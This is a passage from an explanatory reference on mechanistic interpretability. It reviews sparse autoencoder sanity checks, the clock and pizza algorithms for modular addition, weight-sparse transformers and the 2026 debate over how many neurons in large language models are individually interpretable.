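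Sparse autoencoders face a similar difficulty. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of a few items from a long list of directions:

x ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm

Training sets the directions d, and on any one input nearly all of the z values are zero. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a feature of the model. There are often tens of thousands of directions, so researchers usually have a language model describe each one from examples of text that activates it. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to pick out the words that activate the direction.

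In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of them. In many settings, descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models than in the largest. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random input vector.

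The items themselves differed. Those from random models mostly responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers", "small" or "tasks". In trained models, items from later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. One item in the largest trained model responded to phrases about economic development. The descriptions for the random models were often correct, because such a model does produce a characteristic pattern for the word "small", but the score doesn't measure whether the pattern came from learning. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, and they cite work on chess in which SAEs did much better on trained models.

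Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed the directions at random values, another fixed the patterns of activation at random values, and a third let the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 compared with 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model.

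In the third version, training could still change the random directions considerably. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. At that limit, a direction of length 1 has a component of length 0.6 at right angles to its starting direction. Training can freely adjust where that component points, which leaves a lot of room in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions. Even so, an SAE restricted to directions close to random ones should do noticeably worse if the usual scores depend on finding the model's true features.

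### Answers built in beforehand

Researchers can use random networks to identify methods that find things that aren't there. To learn whether a method misses things, they need a network whose workings they already know.

Tracr, a tool that researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The program might, for example, compute what share of the letters so far were an "x". The role of every component is known because the tool assigned it. But the weights are much tidier than those of trained networks, with a separate direction for each of the program's variables. InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, addresses this by training transformers to follow a known program. They are trained so that changing certain components has the effects expected from the program, and changing any other component has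 no effect. Researchers can then check which true connections a circuit-finding method recovers and which false ones it adds, and some methods do better than others. However, this training forces components into separate roles, so a method that succeeds here may do worse on a network trained without this constraint.

Korznikov and colleagues ran a comparable test for SAEs, using artificial activations instead of a network. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation by summing about 20 of them. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 items and a target of 20 active at a time to match the data.

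When all features were equally common, three of the designs reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations but recovered almost none of the features; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some features were much rarer than others, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. This is discouraging for diagnosing failures, because a rare failure may well depend on a rare feature.

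The result depends on the number of features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues had 32. Heap and colleagues did a similar experiment with two (512 features in 256 dimensions), and with suitable settings their SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly. Nobody knows this ratio for a language model, and its features, if it has any in this sense, are also unlikely to point in random directions.

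### Addition on a circle

The experimenters built the answer into these tests, but Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, recovered an algorithm that a network had learned without anyone specifying it. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and the network learned to answer the rest correctly.

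Adding hours on a clock is the same kind of sum, with 12 in place of 113. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Each hour is an angle of 30 degrees, so adding the angles adds the hours. The network also adds angles, using sines and cosines, in three steps.

First, it turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. On the clock, w is 30 degrees. Second, it combines the two points using the standard identities for the sum of two angles:

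cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For 10 and 3 on the clock, the points are (0.5, −0.87) and (0, 1). The identities give 0.87 and 0.5, which are the coordinates of 1 o'clock. Third, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others. Here 1 o'clock scores 1, 2 o'clock scores 0.87 and 7 o'clock scores −1.

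The network's input weights carry out the first step, its attention and neurons the second, and its output weights the third. The network uses five circles instead of one, with w equal to 2πk/113 for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These values of k are called the key frequencies. On the circle for k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the one before it.

Several circles are useful because a single circle leaves some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. With k = 14 alone, an answer too high by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost one full turn. If the network simply added the scores from all five circles, the correct answer would score 5 and this wrong answer only about 1.4.

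A single neuron would probably baffle anyone who didn't know the frequencies. Suppose a simplified neuron follows frequency 42 and, for some fixed b, has activation ReLU(cos(2π·42·a/113)). As a goes from 0 to 6, the activations are 1, 0, 0, 0.75, 0, 0.63 and 0.12. Up to 14, the neuron is active for 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 13 and 14, which have no obvious property in common. But if we increase a in steps of 35, subtracting 113 whenever we pass 112, the first five inputs are 0, 35, 70, 105 and 27. Their activations are 1, 0.998, 0.994, 0.986 and 0.975, the beginning of a smooth wave. The activation changes gradually because 42 × 35 is one more than a multiple of 113, so each step moves the cosine's angle by only 1/113 of a turn.

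A neuron like this would look polysemantic to someone who collected the numbers that activate it, although it has a single role. The real neurons depend on both inputs and are less regular. For 433 of the 512, a formula that uses sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the neuron's variation.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by altering the network. When they replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose by only 3%, and accuracy did not change. Removing any key frequency from the output scores seriously harmed performance, but removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. The explanation therefore omits something in the network that increases its loss. It also omits anything the other 79 neurons do that does not fit the pattern.

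The same analysis revealed how the network acquired its algorithm. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Knowing the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. It memorised the examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until about pass 9,400 it gradually built the circular algorithm, but its error on new examples stayed high, so testing only its answers would not have revealed this progress. Its performance on new examples improved suddenly after that, as it shed what it had memorised.

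Weight decay, a part of training that keeps pushing weights towards zero, appears to drive grokking by favouring the more economical algorithm. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this account to predict two new phenomena, which experiments then confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general solution loses it again. The review describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of this kind of measurement. But researchers could construct the measurements only after working out the finished algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

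### The same answers by another route

Networks can learn this task with different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers modulo 59 instead of 113, and found that many do not use the algorithm described above. They call that algorithm the clock and the alternative the pizza.

The pizza method also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle. It then takes the point halfway between them, inside the circle, and gets the answer from that point's direction. On an ordinary clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre, 15 degrees clockwise from 12. The halfway points for 0 and 1, and for every other pair that adds up to 1 on the clock, lie on the same line. Each answer has its own line, and the area around it forms two opposite slices of the pizza.

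The clock has to multiply one input by the other, which attention can do. The pizza needs only sums and absolute values, and neurons with ReLU produce those easily. It can double the angle of the halfway point, for example, by using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The scores that the two algorithms give to answer c are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

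The extra factor in the pizza is close to zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%.

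The clock and pizza networks both answered every question correctly when using all their circles, so testing their answers could not tell them apart. Zhong and colleagues distinguished them by measuring how the scores depend on the difference between the inputs, and how similarly the scores respond to a small change in each input's vector. The two responses had a similarity of 99% in the pizza network, compared with 33% in the clock network.

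The pizza formula, fitted to the pizza network's scores one circle at a time, accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the clock formula for about 75%. Someone who considered only the clock formula could have taken 75% as decent support for the wrong explanation. The mistake would matter if the network later became noisier, for instance through compression. The pizza explanation predicts that errors would cluster on pairs of inputs that lie nearly opposite each other on the network's circles, while the clock explanation gives no reason to expect this.

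The algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found that the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from clock to pizza as attention weakened. Some networks seemed to mix the two. By their strict criterion, only 34% of their one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the details for later work. They therefore explained only a minority of the networks that solved this simple task.

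McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these differences are less fundamental than they look. They reordered the inputs by each neuron's step size, as with the steps of 35 above, and found the same pattern in clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks without attention. Each neuron is active for a set of neighbouring positions on its circle, and the network combines many such sets to find the answer. They compare clock and pizza to two implementations of one search procedure that store their data differently. They also prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin between right and wrong answers grows only with the logarithm of the modulus (the number divided by, such as 113), and the frequency counts in their trained networks are consistent with this.

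Both accounts can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels. The shared description is better for predicting what a new network will learn, and the detailed one is better for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong. McCracken and colleagues also recount an earlier attempt at a general theory covering both modular addition and the combining of permutations. Another group later reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found a different mechanism. Researchers can evidently misread even small networks whose task they understand completely.

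### Networks trained to be readable

Each of these networks did one narrow task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make small language models easier to analyse. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. Each neuron in such a model has few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many neurons.

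The researchers chose 20 simple tasks in which the model must decide between two continuations, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models that were equally good at predicting code. When the researchers instead disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

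The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them. Only some of the components in these circuits have the same meaning throughout the training data.

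Another circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and classifies the list as nested if the average is high enough. In a long list, the brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so the average falls. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. They then tested longer lists, and the full model made this mistake.

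For a model of a given size, making the weights sparser makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. Because the models people train and use are dense, the result is more informative about networks that could be built than about those already in use.

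### From small networks to large ones

Failures in these experiments carry over to large models more readily than successes do. If a score is just as high for a random network as for a trained one, we can't conclude from the score alone that a larger model has learned something. Comparing against random networks is also practical for models of any size. Méloux and colleagues point out that many controls require no retraining, and that 20 random comparisons are enough for a result at the usual 5% level. A failure on the chip is weaker evidence because a chip differs from a neural network in many ways.

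Nanda and colleagues' success is harder to extend to large models because their conditions were so favourable. They could check their explanation on every possible input, which nobody can do for a language model. They also knew the task, and its mathematics gave them a reason to look for waves. Jonas and Kording make a similar point about the chip, where a researcher who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. In a large model, researchers often don't know what to look for.

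Recovering circuits also takes a lot of work. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took considerable manual effort, and that larger models use more and bigger circuits for much harder tasks. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they examined closely, which they had picked because they looked simple. Automation could reduce the labour, but large models may also contain circuits that overlap and interfere, a problem that hardly arises in a network with one task.

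Still, the small networks show that training can produce a method a person can follow. The addition network learned to use trigonometry without being programmed to, and its method can be written out in a few lines.

Gao and colleagues also made the most direct attempt to connect readable models to ordinary ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's, so that the sparse model can stand in for the dense one. These results are preliminary. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on the longer lists in the bracket task, which is some independent encouragement. That doesn't prove that they average brackets in the same way, but it gives researchers a specific mechanism to look for in them.

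## What single neurons respond to and do in large models

The obvious way to look for such a mechanism in an ordinary model is to examine what each neuron responds to. Researchers tried this for years, but many had given up by 2023. In 2026, several of them returned to it and reported that most neurons can be interpreted after all. Researchers are now debating how much that helps.

### How neurons came to look unreadable

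Researchers usually study a neuron by running the network on many inputs and collecting those that activate the neuron most. When Olah and colleagues did this for InceptionV1 in 2020, they found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They also showed a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of neurons for dogs. They interpreted this as a sign that the network stored unrelated concepts together for lack of room. Language models also have neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. In October 2023, Anthropic described one in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

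*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, argues that polysemantic neurons are an observation and that superposition is only one possible explanation of them. A commenter adds another explanation, that the model may use a single concept that the person looking at the examples doesn't know. The commenter imagines a direction that tracks the entropy of some physical system. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics would see no connection between the examples.

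Another difficulty is that the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 and Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Suppose, for example, that a neuron responds to any list of proper names. Its strongest examples would be team line-ups in sports reports and the names of law firms in legal documents. Two researchers using different texts would give it different labels, both of them wrong.

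In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons. GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. A model then used only that description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other passages, and the team compared the predictions with the real activations. By their most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable, according to Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). Other researchers checked the descriptions that had looked most reliable and found high error rates and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

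The same year, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A rater scored neurons from 0 to 14. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Bricken and colleagues' answer was to stop using neurons as the unit. They trained a sparse autoencoder that replaced the 512 neurons with more than 4,000 features, many of them far easier to label. In full, the SAE described in the previous section computes its list z and the rebuilt activations x̂ like this:

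z = ReLU(E·x + c)

x̂ = b + z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm

Training adjusts E, c, b and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm)

The first term is the squared difference between the real activations and the reconstructed ones. The second is a penalty proportional to the total size of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers choose λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. They also fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making z tiny and the directions long.

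The sparsity penalty also makes the SAE's values for features too low. Suppose x contains one feature with a strength of 3 and λ is 1. An exact copy, z = 3, has no error but a penalty of 3, so the total loss is 3. The loss is lowest at z = 2.5, where the error adds 0.25 and the penalty adds 2.5, for a total of 2.75. If the feature's strength is only 0.4, the loss is lowest at z = 0 and the feature disappears. In general, this loss reduces every isolated feature by λ/2 and deletes those weaker than that. A smaller λ deletes fewer features but leaves more active at once, which makes the list harder to read. TopK, the design that did best in the artificial test described earlier, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest values. This removes the shrinkage, but features outside that number are still lost.

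To measure how much the lost part matters, researchers replace x with x̂ in the running model and see how much worse it predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at one layer of the residual stream usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying a circuit means inserting SAEs at several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

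Many papers gave a more favourable impression because of how they reported the loss. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 8.0 when its activations at one layer are all set to zero, but only to 2.3 when they are replaced with the SAE's version, the SAE has "recovered" 95% of the difference between 8.0 and 2.0. But zeroing a layer does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good in comparison. Bushnaq used the Chinchilla scaling curve, a formula relating loss to computing power that was fitted to the results of many training runs. With its original constants, the loss falls towards a floor of about 1.69, and each doubling of computing power removes roughly a tenth of the remaining loss above that floor. On that curve, a model with a loss of 2.3 was trained with about one eightieth of the computing power of a model with a loss of 2.0.

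In the replies to Bushnaq, a commenter called leogao agreed that the percentages were misleadingly high. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, pointed out that the right curve for a given model is hard to find, but guessed that SAEs could still be useful. SAEs sometimes find things that a search through the neurons misses. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the early layers of that network split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts and found additional curve detectors, which filled gaps in the known set. Finding these detectors is better evidence than a high interpretability score, because researchers already knew about the gaps.

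An engineer who looks for the cause of a wrong answer among an SAE's features may miss it, because the cause may be in the part of the layer's output that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Neurons don't have this problem, since together they are the layer's whole output. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. This removes one of the main reasons for using SAEs despite what they leave out, since circuits built from neurons, the subject of the next section, need not be unmanageably large.

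### The car neurons reconsidered

Cammarata, second author of the 2020 study and founder of the OpenAI labelling project, had done as much as anyone to make interpreting individual neurons look hopeless. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In his October 2026 essay, an informal "working hypothesis" of 26,000 words, he takes back the famous examples.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports a new reading in which the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape they share. The circuit with the dog neurons had been evidence for a stronger claim, that a network can store "car" across a set of dog neurons. If it does, some later neuron has to recover "car" from that combination, just as the toy network with three features and two hidden numbers needed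 Wᵀ to rebuild its input. Cammarata writes that nothing in InceptionV1 does this. He also knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

Cammarata then trained new versions of the network. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He reports that 99–100% were when he kept the size and training data the same but made the kinds of architectural change that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He also varied the size of the network 300-fold. The superposition hypothesis suggests that a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. He instead found coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific cars. This is the most interesting part of his case because it tests a point on which the two views differ. However, he largely relied on his own judgement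 of which neurons were interpretable.

For language models we need a slightly more complicated neuron than the one at the start of this reference. Many current models, including those in the 2026 studies, multiply two weighted sums:

a = SiLU(g) · u

Here g and u are different weighted sums of the same inputs. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Its output is close to zero when g is far below zero and close to g when g is far above zero. If g is 4, the "gate" is open, and the activation is about 7.9 when u is 2 and −7.9 when u is −2. If g is −4, the activation is within about 0.14 of zero for both values of u. This kind of neuron can be strongly positive for one reason and strongly negative for another, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately.

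From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

Cammarata cautions that the 90% figure depends on the depth of the layer, on how weak an activation has to be before he ignores it, and on what he counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have some unrelated uses, until he noticed that it often fired when the next word was about to be "boat". His tool had only covered the text before each word. When he examined smaller samples more closely, considering strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

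Cammarata attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would call the combination arbitrary. A determined person can find some chain of associations between almost any two inputs, so the order in which a neuron acquired its uses is better evidence than the chain alone. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow in this way during training.

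### Removing the weak activations

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), has more conventional experiments. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer in such a model contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

To test how many of the active neurons matter, they first kept only the most strongly activated neurons in each layer for every token and set the rest to zero. Removing 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They found that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above the 97th percentile of its own values or below the 3rd.

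A 2.9% increase in loss is a substantial drop in quality. If the model's loss were 2.0, it would rise to 2.058, which on the Chinchilla curve is the loss of a model trained with about a third of the computing power. This is still far less damage than Bushnaq described for an SAE at a single layer, even though the pruning affected every layer at once. The models differ, so the comparison is loose.

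A small average rise in loss can also hide large rises on a few tokens. If the whole rise of 0.058 fell on one token in a hundred, the loss on each of those tokens would go up by 5.8, and the model would give the right token about 1/330 of its previous probability. An engineer investigating a rare failure would want to know whether it occurred on one of those tokens.

Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which parts of the network caused them and which parts used them. Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that had nearly all the causal importance. They acknowledge that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as one for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

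AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model that read only the description could tell passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This comparison is easy because random text is seldom about anything close to the neuron's subject. The description "places in Colorado" would do well even if the neuron responded only to Denver. Even when the judge is 95% accurate, most of the passages it flags can be mistakes if the neuron rarely fires. If a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage, it will flag about 51 passages, of which about 50 are mistakes.

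In the second, more demanding test, the team switched off a neuron, which made the model worse, then put back activations that another model had guessed token by token from the description. For strong activations, the guesses undid 73% of the damage that the best possible restoration would have undone. In the third test, a model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, since that text did not exist when the agents wrote them.

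All these numbers come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran the pruning test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and measured the share of neurons each had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. Larger models needed a smaller share in all four families of ordinary ("dense") models, which gives some support to Goodfire's view, but 21.5% is still far above 7.8%.

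Part of the difference arises because Tigges and colleagues did not count the neurons in their model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. With those neurons included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule and 12% under a better rule that ranks all the neurons together. The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only tokens of a certain kind, that expert's neurons will appear selective whatever they do. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It is unclear whether this applies to Goodfire's model, because its router depends much less on which token it is handling.

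### What a neuron adds to the text

Neurons can also be studied through what they output, not just the inputs that make them fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that a neuron adds a fixed vector w, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The activation varies from token to token, but whatever made the neuron fire, its contribution is a positive or negative multiple of w.

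Researchers use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to translate a vector in the residual stream into the words that it makes the model more likely to produce. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The Jacobian is a table of how much each number at a later point in the network changes in response to a small change in each number at an earlier point. This table differs from one text to the next, so the method averages it over many positions in many texts to get one fixed table per layer, which it uses for the translation.

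Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the author is John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a clear case of polysemanticity, and an existing automated description of when it fires does not mention John.

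Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, found that in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which they checked by moving neurons' outputs from one layer to another. Earlier work had suggested that each layer encodes things in its own way, which would make a label found at one layer useless at another.

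Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Shone and Dunlap's third finding is that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so they can usually be interpreted individually. Researchers had seen the spread of facts over many neurons as evidence against explaining models through single neurons, since a fact might be unreadable in any one of them.

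The 1% figure depends on the lens. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, and they describe these as a small, privileged part on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If a neuron also contributes to that automatic processing, the lens may miss this, and the neuron's role will look simpler than it is. Averaging also weakens the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average, and they offer an improved version, the J++ lens, that mostly discards those positions.

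### Why the old and new figures disagree

In three years the published share of readable neurons went from 1.7% to about 90%. Part of the increase comes from studying different models. The 2023 figures come from GPT-2 XL and from a single-layer model, whose 512 neurons handled all the processing that a large model can divide among many layers. The labelling tools have also improved. GPT-4 worked from a handful of passages, whereas the agents of 2026 can form a hypothesis and test it by experiment. The published figures don't show how much of the change is due to each, but running the new methods on the old models would help separate them.

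The rest of the disagreement comes from what people count. A neuron that is positive for French verbs and negative for car parts is polysemantic when counted as a whole, but it is two units with one meaning each when its positive and negative activations are counted separately. Similarly, the "John" neuron has two jobs when classified by its inputs but one when classified by its outputs.

How readable a neuron seems probably depends most on how its weak activations are treated. If nearly all of a neuron's influence comes from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its values, a rater who draws 100 examples at random will see about six from those ranges and 94 from the range that Tigges and colleagues could mostly delete. The rater will reasonably conclude that the neuron responds to many different things. Ignoring the weak values is defensible because removing them does little harm to the model's performance,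 but it means that "readable" now covers less of what a neuron does than it did in 2023, when a description had to predict weak activations as well as strong ones.

Researchers also haven't settled where one concept ends and the next begins. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which can count as one thing or two. He thinks the answer matters little and cares more about why things share a neuron. A different approach is to accept that neurons have several meanings and describe each one. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language models to separate a neuron's meanings and revise the descriptions against its real activations. On three open models, these descriptions matched the activations better than descriptions written in a single pass.

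In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to the Goodfire papers by raising an old problem again, asking which texts the results depend on. The response suggests trying gibberish, attempts to trick a model into misbehaving, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. These requests are fair because failures often occur on unusual inputs, where a description that holds for ordinary web text might not hold.

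### Labels and explanations

Critics of the essay mostly accept that its observations are interesting but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* describes the views of three critics, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work, and objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too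 far.

Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far. He said the news was not a full solution and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's complaint has lost some of its force since October, because Tigges and colleagues have published experiments, and Shone and Dunlap, who work elsewhere, reached a compatible result by another method. Hilton's complaint is harder to answer. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because Hilton's figure is about the workings of a model and Cammarata's is about how many of its neurons have a main job. The counting network from the beginning of this reference shows the difference. Its two neurons have perfect labels, "how many inputs are on" and "both inputs are on", but nobody could work out from the labels alone that the network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. That also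 requires knowing that the output is the first neuron minus twice the second.

In a large model the corresponding connections are much harder to read. One neuron affects a later one through the residual stream, and the strength of the connection depends on how much the vector the first writes overlaps with the vector the second reads. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, all writing to a stream of only 4,096 numbers, so most pairs of neurons overlap at least slightly, as the three features in the toy network did, whether or not they are related.

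Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that misleading weights of this kind would remain even with a perfect set of features, because the connections between features would still have to share the narrow stream. They trained a one-layer transformer to study such weights. Anthropic's researchers had earlier seen that many connections in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together.

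The two camps may also agree on more than they seem to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but none in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference noise. If that is right, Cammarata can be correct about the neurons even though the residual stream between them mixes features together.

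Assigning a meaning to a vector also calls for caution because its effect can depend on its strength and on the other vectors added with it. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that, when added to a model's activations, steers the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for one task but, when added together, steer for a third, unrelated task. Hewitt trained these vectors to have these effects, and a neuron's vector may well have more consistent ones. But a neuron adds its vector in varying amounts, always alongside thousands of others, so a label that is right for one amount of the vector on its own could be wrong when the model runs.

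The sheer number of neurons is a more ordinary obstacle. Although larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, they have so many more that the total still rises. inneratom-ai found this in every dense family, again allowing a 2.9% rise in loss:

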